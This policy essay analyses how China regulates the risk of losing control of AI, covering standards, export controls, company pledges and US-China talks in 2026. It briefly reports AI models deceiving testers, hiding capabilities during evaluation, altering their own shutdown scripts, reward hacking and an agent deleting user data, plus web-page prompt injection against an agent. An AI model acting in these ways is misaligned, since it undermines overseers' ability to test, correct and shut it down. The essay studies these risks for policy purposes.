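Chen did not want to slow AI down, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that Beijing was dismissing American calls for a slowdown at the time. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) lists his proposals, which include closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, more research on chips and basic software, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also asked for faster work on dedicated laws covering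 AI research and development as well as its use. Unlike the generative AI rules of 2023, such laws could cover models before their public release.

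## What the language has changed in rules and company practice

China does not yet have the kind of law Chen asked for, which would cover AI research as well as finished products. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it, pass a security assessment and keep prohibited content out of its answers. No binding rule requires the company to check whether its model would deceive testers, copy itself or resist a shutdown. Official concern about loss of control has had more effect on voluntary standards and guidance, and on the reasons ministries give for new restrictions.

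| Instrument | Date | Force | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Binding | General language on AI risk |
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Binding on services for the public | None |
| Export controls on AI technology | October 2026 | Registration binding; list published as a draft | A stated reason, but the controls target misuse and spread |
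| Basic security requirements (GB/T 45654-2025) | April 2025 | Recommended, but closely tied to registration | None among the 31 risks |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Official guidance | Name "operational loss of control" |
| Emergency response guideline | September 2025 | Voluntary | Not explicit |
| TC260 priorities | April 2026 | Work plan | Agent safety and guardrails only |

### National law

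China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) summarises the new language as covering risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, along with support for using AI in cybersecurity. Regulators could cite such wording for a rule on almost any AI danger, but it does not specify which tests developers should run.

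Concordia AI sees a wider strategy of putting AI provisions into existing laws instead of passing a separate one. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, defended that approach in two newspaper essays. She argued, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that AI calls for changes across the legal system, for example in the Road Traffic Safety Law. The approach works well for dangers that an existing law already covers, such as car accidents, but it is harder to see which law would cover a general-purpose model that escapes its developer's control.

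A general AI law remains possible. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times. Scholars' latest proposals mention extreme risks, but the government has not adopted any of the proposals.

### Standards that test mainly for content

TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI, a national standard from April 2025, have the most direct effect on developers. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the self-assessments that companies file with the regulator largely follow TC260's documents. According to Zhang and colleagues, a company first assembles records showing that its training data complies, that it followed the data-labelling rules, and that it has a plan for monitoring the service. It then tests the model against 31 risks in five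 areas: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

TC260 had considered going further. In a February 2024 version of the requirements, it told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, and mentioned models that replicate themselves, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 wrote this before the scientists met in Beijing that March, so it cannot have got the idea of self-replication from their red lines. However, telling providers to pay attention to a risk is much weaker than requiring them to pass a test, and none of the five areas in the 2025 standard covers self-replication.

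The standard's numerical thresholds show that regulators can make companies test a model and meet a pass mark, but the tests mostly concern the model's answers to users. A test for dangerous capability would measure what the model could do if someone misused it or if it stopped following instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore read a little too much into the thresholds when they take them as a sign that regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on capability.

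TC260's emergency response guideline of September 2025 is a voluntary practice guide. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers preparation, early warning, response and recovery. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and tampering with a model. Concordia AI found that the guideline does not explicitly address frontier risks, although the reporting channels it sets up could later be used for them. The guideline classifies even a chatbot sharing hacking techniques as a content security incident. It also recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, which could catch a user asking for help with a weapon but would be less useful against an agent misusing permissions inside the company's own network.

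### TC260's new working group and CAICT's new tests

On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. A group for emerging technologies had previously handled AI safety along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9, and his four deputies come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and the national centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China*.

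The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services in which AI imitates a person
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Work on agents and guardrails could help prevent loss of control, depending on what the group writes. None of the six items is a test for deception or self-replication. The list covers only the most immediate drafting work. The group is also supposed to propose a fuller system of AI safety standards, which would be a better guide to its intentions.

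In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, with a new section on frontier safety that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Three months earlier, a CAICT report had ranked loss of control below leaks from chatbots. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. In the first results, agents that run on personal devices rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. *AI Safety in China* could not establish when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

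### OpenClaw and the guidelines on agents

Regulators moved much faster when a new product caused visible trouble. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". It focused on OpenClaw's potential to spread misinformation and passed a million views on a popular social network.

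Central regulators also restricted the agent's use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing the software. CNCERT also warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand a user's instructions and completely delete emails or important production data, a risk closer to loss of control. Zhang and colleagues call this a limited but real example of an AI system acting against its user's intent, though they accept that it falls far short of a catastrophe.

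In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on agents. Apart from the Framework, these are the official text for developers that deals most directly with loss of control. The Straits Times reports that they ask developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws, and they leave the final decision on an agent's autonomous actions to the user.

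The text is guidance, so it ranks below a ministry rule such as the 2023 measures. Its remedy also depends heavily on the user, as the 2021 ethical norms did. A user with the final decision can stop an agent from deleting a mailbox if the agent asks first and describes its plan accurately.

### The export controls of October 2026

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) was the ministry that put loss of control into a measure with immediate legal effect. On 16 October 2026, it and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others concern medicine and solar panels.

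The public had until 15 November to comment on the list, but companies had to start registering exports of the technologies at once. An exporter must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The duty applies when someone sells or licenses a technology for use abroad. It also applies when the owner of a technology in China becomes a foreign entity, so it could cover a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI start-up.

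The proposal would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict technology that helps people find software flaws. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said the controls would prevent technology from getting out of control and spreading improperly (防范技术失控和不当扩散风险), and would ensure that AI always remained under human control. The spokesperson also mentioned "inherent and derivative risks", terms Xi used in his July speech. But the danger the spokesperson described was an attack on critical infrastructure or government systems by someone who had obtained the technology. The Commerce Ministry used the sentence on human control to justify limiting who can obtain hacking tools, whereas five years earlier, in 2021, the science ministry's committee had written it into an article about people's right to switch AI off.

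The exemptions are generous. The proposed controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences or similar treatment, which the ministry said would make approval almost immediate. According to Xinhua, foreigners could also keep using restricted models through an app, a website or a paid connection to the developer's servers. A company would need a licence to install such a model abroad, but could get one automatically in lower-risk cases, such as installing it on its own overseas cloud.

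An open release is the hardest kind of export to reverse. TC260 had written a month earlier that developers cannot fix every copy of an open model, so a control designed mainly to keep models under human command would probably have treated open releases more strictly. Commenting on Xi's speech in DigiChina's forum, one analyst had found it unclear whether talk of export controls came from worry about alignment or fear of losing know-how. The October text fits fear of losing know-how better, since the same list would also protect Chinese methods for making solar cells and gene therapies. However, its ban on exporting malicious-code technology does restrict a frontier risk.

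Beijing may become stricter about open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that it may regulate them in tiers. Two legal scholars at Tongji University have already proposed tiers based on a model's capability and how widely it could spread. The top tier would contain models that pose serious threats if malicious people acquire them. The scholars also want a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI.

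### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed AI safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards with security assessments, alignment checks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. CnAISDA presented an updated version in July 2025, which five more companies signed. Under the new text, companies should assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Another 13 companies made commitments on agent safety in February 2026, before most of the warnings about OpenClaw.

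Three Chinese companies had already made a more demanding promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai joined 17 other companies in pledging to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish frameworks explaining what they would do if a model reached them. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had published such a framework. The failure is not unique to China, since eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise. Shanghai AI Lab has published a detailed framework with Concordia AI, but it is meant as a model for other developers to adopt.

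Companies also publish little about their tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not released the results. If so, the company takes these dangers seriously enough to test for them, but outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests were or what DeepSeek would have done after a bad result.

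The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, graded nine companies in July 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, and neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), preparation for existential risk was the weakest category across the industry. Because the grades rest largely on what companies disclose, a company that tests privately will score lower than its practices deserve.

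### What companies have done

Z.ai, as Zhipu is now known abroad, is the clearest case of a Chinese developer changing a release because of a dangerous capability. On 14 August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights were available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

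A staged release gives a company time to find problems before it loses control over who uses the model. But two weeks is short, and users can still try to remove the safeguards afterwards. The danger in this case was misuse by hackers, not a model acting on its own. Z.ai's decision still resembled what it had promised in Seoul, which was to take extra precautions if a model had a dangerous capability.

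Other companies have made less visible changes. In 2025 Alibaba published a report on its alignment methods, red teaming and content screening. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. Later that month it reported that Moonshot was curbing offensive cyber uses of its Kimi models. It also described DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to earn a high score without properly doing the task. This work is directly relevant to loss of control because one kind of incident in Framework 3.0 began with models trying to raise their test scores.

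### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform assesses Chinese and foreign models without depending on what developers choose to publish. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform scores each model's capability and safety separately and gives the model a Risk Index in each area. The separate scores help because a more capable model can become more dangerous even if its safeguards stay the same.

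An earlier edition, which Concordia AI summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, tracked the highest index any model had reached so far.

| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures describe the worst models, not the average. Risk stayed low in every area for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models, risk rose early and then fell in the three areas other than loss of control, while biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models. The sharp rise in loss-of-control risk came from xAI's Grok, an American model family. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe.

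Chinese regulation may partly explain why Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. Companies already train their models to refuse forbidden requests because content rules require it, and they can use similar methods for requests about malware or pathogens. Training a model to behave well during a long task, when nobody has asked it for anything forbidden, is a different problem, and no Chinese rule requires companies to solve it.

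In August 2026, a month after version 2.0 of the platform launched, Concordia AI reported a severalfold rise in the indices, far larger than the rises in the earlier edition. Models improved quickly in those months, but a new version can also bring new tests or scoring methods, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

### Frontier safety policies as emergency preparedness

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, argue that Chinese regulators could address many of these gaps with existing procedures. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer names in advance dangerous levels of capability, the tests that would show whether a model has reached them, and the safeguards it commits to applying at each level. In the most serious cases, a policy may commit the developer to withholding the model.

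Their argument begins with the Emergency Response Law, which has the same four phases as TC260's emergency guideline. The first two, preparation and early warning, come before a disaster. Setting thresholds and planning safeguards would count as preparation, and regularly testing for dangerous capabilities would count as early warning, much as China's earthquake agency monitors seismic activity. Xi has called for early warning and emergency response for AI, and the 2025 emergency plan lists AI with earthquakes and epidemics, so regulators could present these policies as carrying out existing instructions.

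The paper also identifies a place for the requirement in the existing registration process, in which companies submit documents and then test their model against the 31 risks. Regulators could require a frontier safety policy as one of the documents and add tests for catastrophic risk, perhaps using those Shanghai AI Lab has developed. At a minimum, the policy would have to set several thresholds above the model's current abilities and specify what the company would do when the model reached each one. California already requires large developers to publish and follow similar frameworks, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

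The Emergency Response Law does not itself require developers to write such a policy. Regulators' record partly supports the claim that they could require one without waiting for a general AI law. TC260 has already applied the four phases to AI, the content tests show that the CAC can make companies test before release, and the OpenClaw warnings show that agencies can react within weeks.

But regulators have not used these powers as the paper recommends. TC260 adopted the four phases in September 2025 without explicitly including frontier risks, and its 2026 priorities did not include tests for dangerous capabilities. The agent guidelines deal mainly with products in use, and the Commerce Ministry chose to regulate exports. So the main obstacle seems to be regulators' priorities rather than a lack of legal tools.

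The proposal's reliance on registration is also a weakness. The generative AI measures cover only public services, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before registering anything. Part of the requirement may fit better in the April 2026 rules on ethics review, which make companies review projects before starting them. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a company respond to an emergency by restricting access to the dangerous model, but a company can't do that once the model's weights are public.

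Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a safety policy works best against dangers people can anticipate and measure, and that it depends on good tests and on companies keeping their word. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to write the requirement into binding rules. Such rules would make it harder for a company to abandon its policy, but they would not stop models from recognising a test and hiding what they can do, a problem TC260 described that September.

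## Conviction, diplomacy or Party control: the competing readings

Chinese regulators could already require companies to test models for deception or self-replication, but so far they haven't. Meanwhile, official warnings about loss of control have become more frequent and explicit. Observers explain this in several ways. Some think officials have come to believe the danger is real. Some see the warnings mainly as diplomacy, and others as a sign that the Party is worried about its hold on information and society. Another view is that concern has grown because Chinese models are now close to the best American ones.

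Few people who offer one of these explanations rule out the others. But the explanations imply different things about where the warnings should appear and what China would give up to act on them, so each can be compared with events, particularly those of September 2026.

### The case for conviction

Analysts who work closely with Chinese experts, such as Concordia AI head Brian Tse, tend to see real concern. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*, an interview with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, Ng said that discussion of frontier AI safety took off in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The official texts since then give reasonable support to the view that the concern is real. TC260 went from one sentence about machines seizing control to describing models that deceive their testers, and Xi himself named loss of control. If officials had only wanted to sound responsible,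 the earlier, vaguer wording would have been enough.

Sheehan and Singer share part of this view. They suggested in 2025 that Beijing might be "giving real weight to what has been predominantly symbolic rhetoric on safety" by working through risks and countermeasures in technical detail. They also noticed that TC260 follows up its guidance quickly. Four months after the first Framework, it issued a draft plan of the standards needed to implement that Framework. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. But the standards it had completed by then included rules on labelling AI-generated content, which have little to do with loss of control.

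A more alarming text appeared on 16 November 2026 in the Party journal Qiushi. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that it warned of an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), usually understood as AI improving itself faster and faster. The text said that in such an event, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In July, Rebecca Arcesati had found it unclear whether China's leaders shared the foreign concern about alignment. The Qiushi text makes her doubt somewhat harder to maintain, because AI with unintended goals is what alignment researchers worry about.

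The text doesn't settle the matter. As jacquesthibs points out, readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The text also doesn't call for slowing AI down.

Climate policy is a precedent for Chinese officials coming to believe in a danger that foreigners raised first. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers genuinely accept that climate change is serious, and dates the turning point to the late 2000s. Chan's best evidence is that self-interest explains only part of what China has done. Worry about imported oil and gas would justify building solar panels, but not moving away from coal, which China has in abundance, or cutting emissions from steel and cement. Chan concludes that AI safety has to become a domestic priority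 for Chinese policymakers and must not look like a foreign demand. Making the same case for AI would require a policy that self-interest can't explain, and nobody has yet identified one.

### The case for diplomatic positioning

Talking about controlling AI requires little of a government and can be useful abroad. Since 2023, Chinese diplomats have usually combined such talk with complaints about technology restrictions and demands for a larger role in making rules. If AI could endanger everyone, they can more easily argue that no country should be left out of the institutions that govern it. Chinese officials can then describe American export controls and alliances as obstacles to safety as well as to trade.

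*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes Beijing's aim as an equal say when countries set AI standards. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Washington think tank CEPA, James Lewis argued before the September summit that Xi wanted to reassert China's status as a peer of the United States and to extract concessions from Trump while giving up as little as possible. Lewis was discussing the whole relationship, including Taiwan and trade, but an AI dialogue between equals would serve both aims.

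Developing countries may be a more important audience than Washington. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan points to a section on "respecting diverse governance models" in the CAC's July 2026 initiative on AI agents, and to Xi's promise to protect cultural diversity. She writes that policymakers in Washington tend to dismiss such lines but are not the target audience. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer calls the popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. A country that hopes to supply AI to much of the world has a commercial reason to appear careful.

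Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning gave a typical answer on 16 November 2026, the same day as the Qiushi text, when a reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. According to China News Service, Mao replied that AI is the common wealth of all humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive small circles. The second point closely follows the 2023 Initiative. Taken separately, the ministry's answer supports the diplomatic explanation and the Qiushi text supports conviction.

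Diplomacy does not explain Framework 3.0 very well. TC260 wrote in it that models had hidden their abilities during tests and that this threatened the validity of testing. A government trying to reassure foreign customers would have little reason to publish that, especially when it relies so heavily on testing.

### The case for Party control

Channing Lee, of the American think tank SCSP, thinks foreigners misunderstand what Chinese officials are arguing about. In SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Lee writes that the American debate is between safety and speed, with the model itself as the main worry, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. Lee accepts that Chinese policy covers frontier risks, but believes the party-state is more immediately concerned about whether AI's spread will weaken its control over information, data and social order.

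Lee's clearest evidence is Chen Yixin's September essay, which began with political rumours and hostile forces. Chen warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and trigger unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of online information. Lee also asks "whose control?" Xi means when he demands human control. The Chinese phrase, 人类控制, refers to humanity in general, but Chinese officials would expect the Party to exercise that control within China.

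Alex Colville of China Media Project makes a similar argument based on the rules that companies follow. He thinks Western observers have been too quick to see agreement. He names Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Singer had cited the Chinese companies' December 2024 pledge as a sign of consensus on safeguards. Colville found that ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge had also contributed to the CAC's content standard, which requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. He infers that the companies probably understood "AI safety" in their pledge largely in this political sense.

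Colville also tested three approved Chinese models by asking them, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programmes and gave stock statements about the government's good work. Alibaba's model recommended some and also praised official efforts.

These findings are strong evidence of what Chinese companies must do to release a product, but weaker evidence of what officials fear from more capable models, since a company can censor its chatbot and also worry that its agents might copy themselves. Colville himself thinks scientists on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

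Confidence in the state could also make officials less afraid of the technology. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by simply pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. The Singapore broadcaster CNA likewise found that Chinese policymakers largely consider AI powerful but governable. That confidence may be common among officials, but TC260's drafters evidently don't all share it, since they described models that altered their own shutdown scripts. An internet blackout in China also would not stop a copy of a model running on a server abroad.

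The Party's insistence on political control also gives it a reason to fear losing technical control of AI. As Sheehan and Singer put it, an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. A leadership that insists on supervising newspapers, companies and churches should be at least as uneasy as other governments about a machine that nobody can supervise. Party control and conviction are therefore compatible explanations for the warnings about escaped models, unless one reads "human control" as referring only to politics.

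Official thinking appears to have broadened beyond content control. In an interview China Media Project published after the Third Plenum of 2024, a specialist said leaders had previously treated AI governance as mostly a matter of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC. The specialist believed they had since come to see it as an issue of national power and geopolitical positioning.

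### The case for catching up

Xiaomeng Lu's explanation, that officials could treat frontier safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, accounts best for the timing. It also overlaps with the diplomatic reading. More than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state signed a call for AI red lines in 2025. Lu argues in her contribution to DigiChina's collection that China's progress in AI gives its leaders a greater incentive to show such people that they share these concerns, especially in markets where AI adoption will affect the competition with America.

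Chinese companies are also talking more openly about technology that could be hard to control. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The companies seem to him to now expect AI as capable as people, but not yet AI far beyond them. If officials share this outlook, they may worry about a misbehaving agent long before they worry about human extinction. Framework 3.0's emphasis on agents is consistent with this.

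China's catching up with the frontier cannot be the whole explanation. TC260 listed loss-of-control risk in 2021 and described AI competing with humans for control in September 2024, before DeepSeek's success convinced many people that China was near the frontier. Some of the incidents in Framework 3.0 may also have involved American models, and Chinese experts could learn to fear an escaped agent by reading about foreign cases.

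### What each explanation would lead us to expect

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Detailed warnings for domestic readers, and some willingness to bear costs | Framework 3.0; Qiushi in November 2026 | No binding test for loss of control |
| Diplomatic positioning | The strongest warnings in texts for foreigners, and few costs | Warnings combined with complaints about export controls | Diplomatic texts are often milder than domestic ones |
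| Party control | Content and political security ahead of everything else | The content standard; Chen's essay | TC260 describes models that deceive testers and resist shutdown |
| Catching up | More concern after Chinese models improve | Politburo session of April 2025; Xi's speech of July 2026 | TC260's warnings of 2021 and 2024 |

The middle two columns are easier to fill in than the last. Officials who sincerely feared loss of control would still complain about chip restrictions, and officials who cared only about diplomacy might still publish a technical guide. The more useful questions are therefore who was supposed to read the warnings and what sacrifices acting on them would require.

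### Domestic or foreign readers?

Sheehan and Singer found evidence on both sides of this question for Framework 2.0. TC260's references to the Global AI Governance Initiative, its official English translations and its calls for countries to share information about threats all suggest that it was writing for foreign readers.

However, the Framework has mostly led to domestic standards, and TC260 released it during China's own cybersecurity week, even though world leaders were about to gather at the UN General Assembly. At the UN meetings, China instead presented a vague plan encouraging other countries to spread AI through their economies. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the Framework was mainly for Chinese readers. If they are right, it is more likely to reflect what its drafters believe and to preview future rules.

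The wider record also suggests that the language on loss of control was aimed at a domestic audience, though the evidence is mixed. China's 2025 Action Plan for foreign governments did not mention loss of control, whereas TC260's guidance for Chinese developers a few weeks later made preventing it a principle. A government using the term mainly to impress foreigners would probably have done the reverse. But the English version of CnAISDA's Paris document was more specific about early warning than the Chinese version, and Xinhua's commentary for domestic readers on Xi's 2026 speech illustrated the danger with biased algorithms and misuse of data.

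After the September summit, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian discussed the planned AI talks for domestic readers in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person connected with the Chinese negotiating side told the account that the two countries planned to make progress on specific issues in November. The account then listed three possible subjects:

- **Definitions:** what counts as a major risk, and which model behaviour counts as severe loss of control.
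- **Incident reports:** which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what follows if it fails to do so.
- **Participation:** a full role for China in AI discussions, and a hearing for more countries.

The second item explicitly covers models that get out of control or escape (模型失控、逃逸). It would go well beyond an offer to stay in touch, because it includes consequences for a country that does not report. The third is the familiar diplomatic demand. The account therefore presented escaped models to Chinese readers as a problem worth negotiating about, and the negotiations as a way to gain a larger role for China.

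The intended audience of these texts is limited evidence, because all of them are public and Chinese officials know that foreigners translate the important ones. A confidential instruction to a ministry, or a laboratory's unpublished test results, would be better evidence of what officials say when foreigners aren't reading.

### Costs and growth

China has so far given up very little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Its binding rules do not require developers to delay a model that might escape their control, and its draft export controls would leave open releases largely unrestricted. The two-week delay to GLM-5.3 was a company's decision. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also notes CnAISDA's limited resources.

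Meanwhile, the government is promoting some of the products that TC260 warns about. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, as Lee notes. Framework 3.0 calls loss of control over agents a prominent risk. Officials can pursue both adoption and safety if agents prove easy to contain, but only the adoption goal has numerical targets and deadlines. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, and little in the 2026 record contradicts that finding.

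Open models would be a harder test of Beijing's conviction. Schaefer expects the danger of releasing them to increase as they become more powerful, and training them is expensive, so companies may eventually want to keep them closed for commercial reasons. Beijing would be giving up influence abroad for the sake of safety if it restricted open releases while companies still wanted to make them, but it would give up almost nothing if it waited until they had lost interest.

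The armed forces do not seem to favour restraint either. Lee finds little evidence of it in their public doctrine, and notes that "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the military, became a formal objective in 2019. The government's promises of human control over weapons have not changed that objective.

China has sacrificed little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but this is only moderate evidence that its officials don't believe in the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about losing control of AI while his company builds some of the most capable models in the world. A government can likewise believe in a danger and decide that falling behind a rival would be worse. Judged only by what it has sacrificed, the US government would not look convinced either, since Trump has called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". China's lack of sacrifice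 shows how it ranks this risk against others, but is weaker evidence of whether its officials believe in it.

### September 2026: the reply to calls for slowing AI

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies and governments to slow development of the most advanced models. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he wrote that doing so globally "will require cooperation with China". He also wrote that the United States should slow China's progress, including by keeping US restrictions on sales of advanced chips.

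On Monday 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. TC260 released Framework 3.0 the same day, one day after Chen's essay came out.

Guo's reply is consistent with the Framework. Amodei had asked China to cooperate in slowing down while the United States continued to restrict its supply of chips. A government that fully believed in the risk of losing control of AI could still refuse those terms, because accepting them would mean falling further behind a rival that was also taking risks. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and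 that it regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

Guo's reply is weaker evidence about how China would respond to a fairer offer. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common American argument that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so neither can. Beijing's answer to Amodei does not prove that China won't, because the American government was not offering to slow down. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added that this was China's position too. China did not propose a mutual slowdown either, and Framework 3.0 still puts innovation first. So there is no sign that Beijing wants to slow down, but nobody has tested whether it would refuse a reciprocal arrangement.

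Other Chinese figures were more welcoming that week. On 15 September, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that China and the United States should build up their dialogue on AI because of "a growing need, for cooperation". Cui no longer speaks for the government, but former ambassadors rarely depart far from its position in public.

### The September summit

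Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Officials had already held what China's Commerce Ministry called a first AI dialogue during the September trade talks.

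*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces official statements in which the two governments described the agreement a little differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", a deadline also given in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue and said the exchange would be "in November 2026". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement, so China's agreement is not evidence that it accepted a new category of risk from machines far more capable than people.

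Kevin Allison, another contributor to Lewis and colleagues, had predicted before the summit that it could produce at most a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. He reasoned that the two sides define risk differently, because Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Party. His prediction was accurate, but his explanation may be wrong, since two governments that distrust each other would probably start with talks and a hotline even if they agreed completely about the risk. Emily Otto argued in the same collection that the control problem is common ground, since either country would try frantically to stop a self-improving system that had gone wrong.

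The incident channel is slightly better evidence of concern about loss of control than of concern about political content. If Beijing cared only about rumours and dissent, it would have little reason to want prompt warnings from Washington about a misbehaving model. But officials could also use the channel to report cyberattacks by criminals, and being America's partner in it confirms the status that Lewis thinks Xi wants. China also did not have to change any domestic rules to agree to it.

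Xinhua's Japanese service reported that on 28 September, two weeks after condemning "fearmongering", spokesperson Guo said China was ready to continue communicating with the United States through the government dialogue on AI. He also emphasised the central role of the UN. These positions are compatible if Beijing accepts talks about risk when it helps set the terms and objects only when others set them.

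### What happened in November

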